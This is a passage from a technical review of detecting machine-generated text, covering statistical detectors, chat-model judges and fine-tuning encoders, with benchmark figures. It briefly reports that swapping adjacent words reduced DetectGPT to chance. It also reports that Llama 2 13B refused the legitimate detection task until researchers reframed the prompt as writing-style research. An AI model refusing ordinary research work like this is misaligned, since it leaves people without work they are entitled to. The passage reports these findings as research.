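| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

For the last column, the researchers swapped two neighbouring words in every sentence of more than 20 words. This reduced DetectGPT to chance overall. On news articles its AUROC fell to 0.34, so it usually rated the altered machine texts as more human than the human ones. A likely reason is that some of DetectGPT's rewrites repaired the word order and so became more probable than the text under test. Fast-DetectGPT also lost accuracy but stayed far above chance.

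Detection also gets worse when the scoring model differs from the generator. On news articles written by Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.93 when it used the same model for scoring, and 0.70 when it used the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo. A possible reason given in the paper is that their training data overlap too little with Llama 2's. Average log-likelihood, the simplest method, can fail even when the models match. On Wikipedia-style text by the same Llama 2 model, with that model also scoring, it had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while Fast-DetectGPT had 0.88. Llama 2's probabilities could therefore help identify its text, but differences between contexts hid this signal in the average.

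Short texts are hard to classify because their d tends to be smaller. If each token adds the same average amount to the numerator of d, the numerator grows in proportion to the length L, while the standard deviation in the denominator grows only with √L, so d grows with √L. Twenty tokens like those in the museum phrase would have a d of 3.4, twice the value for five. In tests by Hans and colleagues, the detection rate also rose with the number of tokens.

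Some human texts are predictable because the scoring model has memorised them. The US Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, well within the machine range, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues examined fell below the threshold. Imperfect English doesn't seem to cause the same problem. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67 percent of essays from a forum for English learners, and the same percentage of versions with corrected grammar.

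### A reversed sign

These methods differ in whether a high score indicates machine or human text, so the scores are easy to misread. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of texts for testing detectors, and *CrisisFake* both multiply Binoculars scores by −1 so that machine texts rank higher.

*Detecting the Machine* presents a "polarity inversion" as one of its main findings. Using raw perplexity as the machine score gave results below chance, and reversing the scores gave an AUROC of about 0.91. But the raw score treats machine text as less predictable than human text, while statistical detectors have relied on the opposite assumption since at least 2019. The result confirms that usual assumption for ChatGPT and Mistral-7B and doesn't show that newer models have reversed it.

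For other statistics, theory doesn't reliably predict whether a high value indicates machine or human text. One old baseline averages the entropy of the scoring model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. In the tests in *Fast-DetectGPT*, higher entropy weakly indicated machine text when the detector had to identify news articles by five open models (AUROC 0.57), but human text when it had to identify stories by the same models (0.38). For ChatGPT's texts, the AUROC was 0.27, so higher entropy again indicated human text. Reversing the scores would improve detection of ChatGPT's texts but worsen it for the open models' news articles.

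### English and Russian texts in LLMTrace

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) provide a harder test in *LLMTrace*. They collected human texts in English and Russian and had 38 language models write new texts based on them, shorten or expand them, or restyle earlier output to look more human. About 60 percent of the texts are machine-generated. They ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with the default thresholds, which come from English data.

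The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and F1, assuming that exactly 60 percent of the texts in each language are machine-generated.

| Detector | Language | Accuracy | F1 | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | English | 60.3% | 0.53 | 38% | 6% |
| Binoculars | Russian | 41.2% | 0.02 | 1% | Close to 0% |
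| Fast-DetectGPT | English | 68.9% | 0.69 | 59% | 16% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Russian | 64.3% | 0.69 | 67% | 40% |

In Russian, Binoculars labels almost every text as human, and doing so for every text would be right about 40 percent of the time. Fast-DetectGPT has the same F1 in both languages but wrongly flags far more of the human texts in Russian. Labeling every text as machine-generated would give an F1 of 0.75, higher than either detector's.

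Tolstykh and colleagues conclude that detection on this dataset requires training on similar texts. Such training works, since their fine-tuned Mistral-7B reaches an accuracy of about 98.5 percent in both languages. Their evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because they report no AUROC for Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. Those detectors' scores may rank the Russian texts well and only need a different threshold. DetectGPT has AUROCs of 0.61 in English and 0.59 in Russian, but it is also the weakest of these methods in other tests.

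The scoring model is another possible cause. Hans and colleagues had already found that Binoculars misses many machine texts in Russian, Arabic, Bulgarian and Urdu but rarely flags human ones. They attribute this to the Falcon models' limited ability in these languages and expect a stronger multilingual pair to do better. A model that predicts Russian poorly assigns low probability to both human and machine text, which leaves little difference to measure.

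### Asking a chat model

A chat model can say directly whether a text is AI-generated, but a bare "yes" or "no" gives no ranking and therefore no AUROC. If the user has access to the model's token probabilities, a better method is to compute a score from them. *CrisisFake* asks whether a post is human-written or AI-generated and computes the log-probability of each answer by summing over its tokens. A softmax over the two results gives the score, as in the fill-in-the-blank method for encoders. With −1.2 for "AI" and −0.5 for "human", for example, the score for "AI" is 0.33. Unlike those encoders, a chat model has been trained to follow instructions, and its training data probably included a good deal of text about AI-generated writing.

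*Detecting the Machine* tested seven chat models, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the six open models. The table gives their AUROCs with no examples in the prompt and with a few labelled examples.

| Model | HC3, no examples | HC3, with examples | ELI5, no examples | ELI5, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
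| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The two smallest models performed close to chance without labelled examples. Adding examples made every larger model worse, and Qwen2.5 14B fell well below chance. Larger models weren't always better, since Llama 2 13B outperformed the slightly larger Qwen2.5 14B.

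The wording of the question had a large effect. Llama 2 13B tended to answer "no" whatever the text, and its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.71 in a first version of the experiment. The researchers then asked "Was this text written by a human?" instead of about AI, and described the task as research on writing styles because the model tended to refuse to detect AI text. They also measured the model's average preference for "yes" or "no" over 50 prompts and subtracted it from each result. After these changes, the AUROC was 0.81 on both corpora.

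The subtraction, like the correction by Liusie and colleagues, only moves the threshold, so the gain in AUROC must have come from the new wording of the question or from other corrections to the code. The paper, however, describes both the new question and the subtraction as necessary.

GPT-4o-mini's result of 0.909 on ELI5 is the best in the table, but its prompt listed seven features to rate from 0 to 10, including formulaic phrases, neat structure and the lack of a personal voice. The score was the average of these ratings. The prompt also mentioned ChatGPT-3.5 as a typical source of short AI texts, and ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in HC3. The model used no labelled examples, but the people who wrote the prompt had a good idea of what the machine texts looked like.

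The test also had only 200 texts per corpus. If half were human-written, the 95 percent margin of error around 0.909 is about 0.04 either way. Perplexity under GPT-2 Small takes far less compute and had an AUROC of 0.907 on the full ELI5 test set. On HC3, it had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.847 for GPT-4o-mini.

Tests of step-by-step reasoning were even smaller. Llama 2 13B reached an AUROC of 0.898 on ELI5 when it analysed each text before answering, but the test used only 30 texts, so the margin of error is about 0.12. The paper describes the gains from reasoning as the most consistent, but reasoning lowered the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on both corpora.

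Even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a detector is reliable. Suppose a chat model correctly classifies all 49 texts, 24 of which are human-written. A model that wrongly flags 12 percent of human texts would still classify all 24 correctly about one time in 20, since 0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05. The result is compatible with a false-positive rate of over 10 percent, which is far too high for accusing students. It is even weaker evidence if several of the texts share an author or a prompt.

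*Detecting the Machine* also claims that a model can't reliably detect its own output. The only evidence is from Mistral-7B, which wrote the machine answers in ELI5 and had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 as a detector. This is weak evidence, because Mistral-7B may be bad at the task. In the self-detection study from 2023, ChatGPT and Bard recognised their own texts with high accuracy.

All seven chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. Their results don't indicate how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

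### What each method assumes in advance

The methods differ in how much they assume about machine text before they see any examples.

| Method | Assumed difference | What labelled texts still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | Machine text is more probable | The threshold, which shifts with subject and scoring model |
| Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars | Machine text is more probable than its context suggests | The exact threshold, somewhere above 0 for d or below 1 for B |
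| Chat model with a yes/no question | Whatever the model has learned about AI writing | The wording, the direction of the scores and the threshold |
| Chat model with a list of features | The features that the prompt's author chose | Whether those features fit the generator, and the threshold |
| Encoder with two label names | None | Which features matter, their direction and the threshold |

Binoculars' threshold of 0.901 was set on labelled reference texts, then used unchanged for generators and subjects outside that set. An encoder given only two label names has no comparable starting point. Its size is not the problem, since the larger XLM-RoBERTa has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

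## Fine-tuning an encoder on labelled human and machine text

In fine-tuning, an encoder learns from labelled examples which features of a text matter, which label they indicate and where to set the threshold. Preparing the examples is most of the work, because the encoder will learn any difference between the two classes, including differences unrelated to whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

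### Collecting and cleaning the texts

The human texts should date from before good text generators were widely available. Otherwise some of them may be machine-generated, and the encoder learns from wrong labels. The human texts in *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in eight languages, were all published before 2022 and cover six kinds of writing: academic papers, news, fiction, Wikipedia articles, general web pages and pages written to rank well in search engines. For each language and kind of writing, the benchmark has 3,000 human texts and 3,000 machine texts, or 144,000 texts per class in total. The machine texts come in equal shares from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max.

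The machine texts should match the human ones in topic, genre and length. Wu and colleagues had a language model summarise each human text in one sentence and then write a new text from the summary, with the genre and a target length in the prompt. The machine texts averaged 534 words and the human texts 567. Summarising old texts also keeps the topics in the same period. If the machine texts mentioned events of 2024 and the human texts didn't, the encoder could learn to rely on recent names.

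In less carefully built datasets, a text's length can reveal whether a human or a machine wrote it. AbjadGenEval is a 2026 shared task for languages written in the Arabic script, in which teams build systems from the same training data and the organisers score them on a hidden test set. *GATech at AbjadGenEval Shared Task* (Khamis, 2026) reports that the human texts in the Arabic training data average 632 words and the machine texts 303. An encoder trained on this data can do well by labelling long texts as human, but it will then miss long machine texts. A user can check for this problem by training a simple classifier on word count alone. If it gets clearly more than half the labels right on balanced data, length helps predict the class.

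Both classes also need identical cleaning. Chat models often add asterisks for bold type or an opening line such as "Here is the article", while web pages leave behind menu items and "Read more" links. One script should remove all of these from every text. Filters can also create differences between the classes. Wu and colleagues describe removing human texts with very high perplexity and a few with very low perplexity. If they didn't filter the machine texts in the same way, the task may have become slightly easier, because human texts with very low perplexity are the most like machine text.

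### Splitting by source document

The user now divides the texts into training, validation and test sets. All texts from the same source document belong in the same set, as with the Bengali pairs.

The risk that a test text also appears in the training set in another version grows with the number of versions. For *Mixture of Detectors*, Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025) collected 80,000 English texts, half of them human-written, and used 70 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They also made a larger collection containing the original of each text and five copies with changes such as misspellings, synonyms or invisible spaces. Assigning each of those 480,000 versions to a set at random, in the same proportions, would give a test text a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of having at least one other version in the training set, and the encoder could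 then classify test texts using memorised versions.

Wu and colleagues used two thirds of their texts for training and one third for testing, with the same mix of languages, genres and generators in both. They don't mention keeping each human text in the same set as the machine text based on its summary. If they assigned texts at random, two thirds of the test texts would have their counterpart in the training set. This overlap probably matters less than it would if the machine texts were paraphrases, because the two texts in a pair share a topic but few sentences.

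### Choosing the settings

The software adds a new classification head with two outputs, "human" and "machine", to the pretrained encoder. Before training, the user has to choose at least a learning rate, a maximum input length and a number of epochs.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Wu and colleagues and Khamis both used 2 × 10⁻⁵. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales each update so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. A rate that is far too high destroys what the encoder learned in pretraining, so many recipes raise the rate gradually at the start. Most also lower it towards the end. Khamis also gave each layer 0.95 times the rate of the layer above. In a 24-layer encoder, the lowest layer then has a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which protects its general knowledge of the language.

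The length limit is the maximum number of tokens the encoder reads. Lekkala et al. and Khamis set it to 512, the maximum for many encoders, and the software cuts off the rest of the text. For longer documents, Wu et al. suggest splitting the text into chunks and classifying each one. A lower limit makes training faster but leaves less evidence per text.

Training typically takes two or three epochs, or passes through the training set. The number of updates also depends on the amount of data and on the batch size, which is the number of texts the software averages over for each update. Wu and colleagues trained on 192,000 texts for three epochs with batches of 32, which comes to 18,000 updates. Khamis trained on 5,298 texts for two epochs with batches of 64, or about 166 updates.

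A more elaborate head rarely helps with so little data. Khamis compared mean pooling with two methods that learn which layers and tokens to emphasise. On the test set, mean pooling had an F1 of 0.75 and the others 0.71 and 0.70. Khamis suggests that the extra weights needed more examples. Khamis reports only one result per method, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

### The loss and one update

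Training reduces a number called the cross-entropy loss. For one text it is

L = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability of "machine" and y is the label, 1 for machine and 0 for human. Only one of the two terms counts for any text, so the loss is simply the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

| Probability of the correct label | Loss |
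|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |

A model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. A new head with small random weights usually starts close to this loss.

To see what an update does, suppose the encoder outputs the vector (0.6, 0.8) for a machine text and (0.8, 0.6) for a human one. To keep the arithmetic short, all head weights start at zero instead of at random values. The head's two outputs are then zero for both texts, so p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

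The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For the "machine" output, it is the predicted probability minus the label:

∂L/∂z = p − y

This is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the machine text and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the human one. Multiplying it by the text's vector gives the gradient for the weights of that output. The average over the two texts is

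½ · [−0.5 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 · (0.8, 0.6)] = (0.05, −0.05)

With a learning rate of 1, far higher than in practice, the "machine" weights become (−0.05, 0.05). The "human" weights get the opposite update and become (0.05, −0.05). The new outputs are:

| Text | "Machine" output | "Human" output | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.505 | 0.683 |
| Human, (0.8, 0.6) | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.683 |

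The classifier now labels both texts correctly, but only by a narrow margin. What the two vectors share cancelled out in the average, so the head learned the direction in which they differ. The labels also determined which side of that direction means human and which means machine, which neither a random head nor a pair of label descriptions can do reliably.

Training also changes the encoder. The loss would fall further if the machine text's vector moved in the direction (−0.1, 0.1), the difference between the two sets of head weights, and the human text's vector moved the opposite way. One step on each text's own loss, again with a learning rate of 1, would move the vectors to about (0.55, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.55), increasing the distance between them by half. In a real encoder, the software passes this gradient back through all the layers and changes their weights slightly. Since the same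 weights process every text, a change that helps with only one text tends to be outweighed by changes that help with others, while differences that many texts share grow with each update.

If the loss on balanced data is still around 0.693 after several hundred updates, training has usually failed. The model then gives every text a probability near 0.5 and gets about half the labels right, as an untrained encoder would. Common causes are a learning rate that is too high, labels in the wrong order and a bug that keeps the weights from changing. A good test is to train on 20 texts for many epochs, because a working setup can memorise them and bring the loss close to zero.

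The loss that suggests a model has learned nothing from the text depends on the class balance and the loss function. If 90 percent of the texts are human-written, a model that ignores the text and always predicts a 10 percent chance of "machine" has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.325. Khamis used focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives the correct label, so that easy texts count for less. With the common choice of γ = 2, a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.173.

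### When to stop

The training loss tends to keep falling even when the encoder is only memorising its examples. The validation set shows whether the improvement carries over to other texts. Abiola, Tewodros and colleagues (2025), in *CIC-NLP at GenAI Detection Task 1*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT for a shared task on machine-generated text and published these figures:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
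|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| Validation loss | 0.241 | 0.286 | 0.155 |
| Validation F1 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.953 |

In the second epoch, the validation loss rose even though F1 improved. This can happen when a model classifies more texts correctly but becomes very confident about some of its mistakes. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 adds five times as much to the loss as giving it 0.4, but each counts as one error in F1. Stopping training at the first rise in validation loss would have kept the model from epoch 1 instead of the best one.

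Early stopping therefore usually includes a patience setting, the number of epochs without improvement after which the software ends the run. Lekkala and colleagues set the patience to two epochs when they fine-tuned five English encoders on their larger collection. But they trained for only three epochs, so the rule could not have ended a run early. In runs this short, validation data is mainly useful for picking the best epoch afterwards. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and always tested the final model, so that they treated all encoders the same way.

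The validation set also has to be large enough. Khamis used nearly all the data for training and kept only two texts for validation. All three pooling methods classified both texts correctly, so the scores could not be used to choose the best method or decide when to stop training.

### How much of the encoder to train

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The cheapest alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only the head, which amounts to a linear probe. Low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, are a compromise. They leave each large weight matrix W as it is and add the product of two narrow ones:

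W′ = W + B · A

In the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, W is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so together they have 12,288 weights. Adapters usually go on two matrices in each of the 12 layers, which makes 294,912 trainable weights. B starts at zero, so the encoder initially behaves as it did after pretraining.

The table compares the three options for this encoder, which has about 278 million weights. The memory figures cover the weights, gradients and AdamW's running averages at 32-bit precision. Intermediate results need extra memory that depends on batch size and text length. The label counts are rough guides.

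| | Head only | Low-rank adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights | About 1,500 | About 300,000 | 278 million |
| Memory | 1.1 GB | 1.1 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Labelled texts | Tens to hundreds | Hundreds to thousands | Thousands |
| Stability | Nearly the same result every time | Some variation between runs | Occasional failed runs, mostly with little data or high learning rates |

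Training only the head is also fast, because the software can compute each text's vector once and store it. But the head can only use differences that the frozen vectors already contain. Probes by Quaremba and colleagues on a larger model suggest that these differences can be enough, since the probes did better than a fully fine-tuned encoder trained on the same 1,500 texts. With many thousands of varied texts, full fine-tuning has more room to improve because it can create new differences. Adapters are convenient for users who need several detectors, such as one per genre, because each adapter takes up about one megabyte and they can all share one encoder.

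### Multilingual or single-language encoders

A multilingual encoder isn't necessarily better at a given language than an encoder trained only on that language. XLM-RoBERTa base has 278 million weights, but about 190 million of them belong to its vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. Its transformer layers are about the same size as those of the English BERT base, but they handle a hundred languages. A single-language encoder uses all of its layers for one language, and its vocabulary splits that language's words into fewer pieces, so more text fits into 512 tokens.

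The amount and quality of pretraining seem to matter at least as much as whether an encoder specializes in one language. On the Bengali paraphrases, three multilingual encoders reached about 91 percent after fine-tuning, and the Bengali-only BanglaBERT reached 88 percent. A user with a good single-language encoder should probably try a multilingual one too.

Multilingual encoders have a clear advantage when labelled texts exist only in another language. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa only on English texts and tested it in the other seven languages. Its macro F1 ranged from 94.8 in Arabic to 99.3 in Portuguese. mDeBERTa did slightly better, and its lowest score was 97.1, in Chinese. The test texts differed from the training data only in language, since the generators and kinds of writing were the same.

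### Results on texts like the training data

On the main test by Wu and colleagues, which mixes all languages, genres and generators, XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 99.95 and mDeBERTa 99.96. On a balanced test of 96,000 texts, that means about 50 errors or fewer. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of human texts, both scored 99.50, the highest possible score at that false-positive rate, so they caught practically every machine text. Binoculars scored 75.87 on the main test. The best statistical detector, which measures how much a language model changes a text when asked to correct its grammar, scored 83.22.

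The next table gives macro F1 by language. The full-text columns show encoders trained and tested on the same language. The other columns show results on texts cut at a sentence boundary to at most 64 tokens.

| Language | XLM-RoBERTa, full texts | mDeBERTa, full texts | XLM-RoBERTa, 64 tokens | mDeBERTa, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.96 | 99.96 | 98.92 | 99.13 |
| German | 99.75 | 99.92 | 98.55 | 98.47 |
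| French | 99.90 | 99.97 | 97.34 | 97.80 |
| Spanish | 99.88 | 99.95 | 97.52 | 97.12 |
| Portuguese | 99.91 | 99.97 | 98.48 | 96.14 |
| Russian | 99.65 | 99.89 | 97.25 | 97.25 |
| Arabic | 99.75 | 99.94 | 97.62 | 98.22 |
| Chinese | 97.32 | 97.47 | 97.80 | 98.28 |

The Chinese figures for full texts are probably misprints. Both equal the averages at the end of their rows and are lower than the scores for much shorter texts. Wu and colleagues also write that mDeBERTa exceeds 99 percent in every language. Scores on full texts hardly differ among the other languages.

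Text length matters more, with XLM-RoBERTa's average rising from 97.3 at 64 tokens to 98.8 at 128, 99.7 at 256 and 99.9 at 512. A short text has fewer places where human and machine writing can differ, so chance has more influence on the result. For example, average log-likelihood varies about twice as much among 64-token human texts as among 512-token ones.

The task becomes harder with a third class, human texts that a language model has polished, expanded or shortened. With three classes, XLM-RoBERTa has a macro F1 of 94.4 and mDeBERTa has 96.8.

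Results from shared tasks are less favourable. The 2025 GenAI detection task received official submissions from 36 teams for English and 27 for its multilingual part, according to the organisers' overview, *GenAI content detection task 1* (2025). The multilingual BERT that Abiola and colleagues entered in the multilingual part had an accuracy of 73.5 percent and a macro F1 of 0.727. It recognised 88 percent of the machine texts but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the human ones.

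Khamis used multilingual E5-large, a 24-layer embedding model, to reach an F1 of 0.75 on the Arabic part of AbjadGenEval. For the Urdu part, Hendi (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa. *XLMR-Urdu at AbjadGenEval Shared Task* reports an F1 of 0.887 and the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on human and machine texts. The Arabic score is hard to interpret without an accuracy figure. If it is the F1 for the machine class on a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, labelling every text as machine-generated would score 0.67.

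### Why scores range from 73 to over 99 percent

A fine-tuned encoder's performance seems to depend most on how closely the test texts resemble the training texts. Abiola and colleagues' model had an F1 of 0.953 on validation texts from the training collection and 0.727 on the official test, which included languages missing from the training data.

Wu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion, because they keep the encoder and the training recipe constant. XLM-RoBERTa's macro F1 falls from 99.95 to 99.2 on texts from new generators, to 94.8 on new kinds of writing, and to 77.3 on machine texts that other models have paraphrased. mDeBERTa's falls to 73.4 on the paraphrased texts. The scores of these two encoders therefore span almost the whole published range.

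The texts also differ in difficulty. The Bengali texts average only 44 words, and each machine text closely paraphrases a human one. The texts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are over ten times as long, and the machine texts were generated from a one-sentence summary, which left more room for the generators' own writing habits.

The gap in length between the Arabic classes is a more likely cause of the low Arabic score than the amount of training data, if the test texts didn't have the same gap. Khamis had 5,298 texts, compared with 192,000 in the larger benchmark, but XLM-RoBERTa reached about 91 percent on the Bengali texts with only about 4,000. Khamis mentions reliance on length as a possible weakness but didn't test for it. Hendi takes a similar view of the Urdu data, where the characteristics of the dataset and the quirks of particular generators largely determined how well the detector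 worked on new texts.

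## Where fine-tuned classifiers fall back toward chance

If a fine-tuned encoder relies on a difference in length, topic or formatting between its training classes, its accuracy drops on texts where that difference is missing.

In its English experiments, *TSM-Bench* fine-tuned mDeBERTa to distinguish human-written Wikipedia text from articles GPT-4o had written from only a title. The detector classified 100 percent of the test texts correctly. An analysis of its decisions found that it relied heavily on the section-heading symbols "==" and "#". On passages GPT-4o had written for specific editing tasks, such as summarising an article, the same detector was correct 50.2 percent of the time.

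*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes a similar pattern across datasets. The features that best separated human from machine text in the training data were also the most sensitive to changes in domain, formatting and length.

### Holding out one condition at a time

A hold-out test can reveal such shortcuts, which go unnoticed on a test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training texts because they work there too. The user removes one domain, generator, language or writing task from the training data, trains the detector on the rest, and tests it on what was left out. If everything else stays the same, the removed condition explains the loss in accuracy. Holding out each of ten domains in turn requires training ten detectors, each on nine domains.

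In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the effects of new domains and new generators on FAID, a benchmark with three classes (human, machine and mixed). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on student theses and paper abstracts, with machine text from four families of generators. The classifier was 93.7 percent accurate on similar texts and 92.7 percent accurate on academic texts from three new generators. On English-test essays, its accuracy was 72.7 percent with the familiar generators and 67.7 percent with the new ones. Changing the domain alone therefore lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with one point for changing the generators alone.

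The threshold should also stay fixed across test sets. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) chooses one threshold on validation data and keeps it for every new domain and generator. Choosing a new threshold for each test set would hide part of the drop in performance, since a user without labelled texts from the new domain couldn't do the same. Reporting the AUROC as well shows whether the detector still tends to score machine-generated texts above human ones.

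### A plain RoBERTa against specialised detectors

Before changing the test conditions, Shen and colleagues tested how well a plain detector works on familiar texts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with a single linear head on four benchmarks and compared it with the detector that each benchmark's creators had designed or found to be best.

| Benchmark | Texts | Measure | Specialised detector | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
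|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | Peer reviews, five generators | TPR at 0.1% FPR on GPT-4o's reviews | 63.5% | 100.0% |
| MAGE | Ten domains, 27 generators | AUROC | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| FAID | Theses and abstracts | Three-way accuracy | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| MIRAGE | Five domains, 17 generators | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 (base), 0.963 (large) |

On the peer reviews, RoBERTa did better than the other method for all five generators, including two that neither had seen in training. On MAGE, it was compared with a Longformer, an encoder that reads up to 4,096 tokens. RoBERTa reads only 512, but it scored within 0.008 of the Longformer and moved ahead after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the test texts (0.782 against 0.750). Shen and colleagues describe the FAID result on familiar texts as essentially a tie, although RoBERTa is 1.9 points behind, a gap much larger than the variation of about 0.1 points between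 its training runs. On essays, the new domain, RoBERTa is 9.9 points ahead of FAID's own detector.

Papers that introduce a new detector often compare it with OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text, without fine-tuning that detector on the new benchmark. On MIRAGE, the OpenAI detector has an AUROC of about 0.51, while the specialised detector reaches 0.934. A plain RoBERTa-base also reaches 0.934 after training on the same 500 pairs of texts, so the gain over the old detector comes from the training data, not the new design.

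That is a good argument against using the old detector as the only baseline, but there are reasons to keep it in the table. It shows how well a user without labelled texts could do with a free download, and its weights never change, so results from different papers are comparable. It also does better on MAGE, with an AUROC of 0.725, than any detector that Shen and colleagues trained on another benchmark, probably because MAGE includes generators from the GPT-2 era.

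On the Bengali paraphrases, the fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa is 42 points ahead of its zero-shot version, but only about 14 ahead of the support vector machine, which also learned from labelled texts.

### From one benchmark to another

Shen and colleagues then tested each detector on the other benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, with OpenAI's old detector in the last row.

| Trained on | Tested on peer reviews | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
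|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.785 | 0.752 |
| MAGE | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.718 | 0.787 |
| FAID | 0.949 | 0.551 | 0.997 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.920 | 0.976 |
| GPT-2 text | 0.605 | 0.725 | 0.459 | 0.511 |

The detector trained on peer reviews falls from a perfect 1.000 to 0.533, nearly chance, on MAGE's mixture of stories, news and forum posts. Moving the threshold would hardly help, since even the best one would give an accuracy of about 52 percent if the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width.

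Transfer in the opposite direction is much better, with an AUROC of 0.931. Peer reviews seem easy to classify, since all three detectors trained on other modern benchmarks do well on them. But a detector with a high AUROC can still fail in practice. The MIRAGE detector has an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but catches only 4.2 percent of the machine texts when the threshold is set to flag 1 percent of the human ones.

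Training on several benchmarks at once doesn't solve the problem. Shen and colleagues combined three benchmarks in different ways and tested on the fourth. The best AUROC on MAGE was 0.610. On FAID it was 0.828, lower than the 0.920 from training on MIRAGE alone.

Detectors released for general use have similar trouble. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on academic texts that language models had polished, and its F1 was between 0.98 and 1.00 on similar texts. A released RoBERTa detector for ChatGPT's answers scored between 0.28 and 0.74. In *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) tested the MAGE-trained Longformer on social media posts in 22 languages. Its AUROC was 0.46, while XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on such posts reached 0.955.

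Length alone doesn't explain these losses. *Detecting the Machine* tested five fine-tuned encoders on length-matched answers. Each had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts like those it was trained on, but did worse when trained on one of the two question-and-answer collections and tested on the other.

Some transfers to other datasets do work. Shen and colleagues' MAGE detector averaged an AUROC of 0.988 across HC3's five kinds of questions and answers. At 1 percent FPR, it caught 89.6 percent of the machine texts in HC3, compared with 80.1 percent in MAGE itself.

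The choice of encoder can also matter. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, an early multilingual benchmark, trained detectors on Wikipedia text and tested them on Reddit answers by the same GPT-3.5 model. RoBERTa was close to chance, but ELECTRA got 87.9 percent right. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 both learned to spot replaced tokens in pretraining, which *Feature-Augmented Transformers* suggests is one reason DeBERTa-v3 transferred more evenly in its tests. But when Wang and colleagues changed the generator instead of the domain, RoBERTa did better than ELECTRA on paper abstracts, with an average accuracy of 95.9 percent compared with 72.5.

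### Confident errors

Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, for each domain in turn. They kept the generators the same so that only the domain changed. The average AUROC fell modestly, from 0.982 to 0.934, but TPR at 1 percent FPR fell from 80.1 to 58.8 percent. That rate ranged from 86.6 percent on posts from a debating forum to 27.4 percent on news articles.

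The ten tests together covered 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts. The detectors gave 99.4 percent of the texts a "machine" score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and 69 percent of these confident predictions were right. They gave 3,019 of the human texts (60.4 percent) a score of at least 0.95.

About 31 percent of the 9,940 confident predictions were wrong, or roughly 3,080. Of these errors, 3,019 were human texts labelled as machine-generated, and only a few dozen were machine texts labelled "human". With the threshold at 0.5, the detectors caught about 99 percent of the machine texts and falsely flagged about 60 percent of the human ones.

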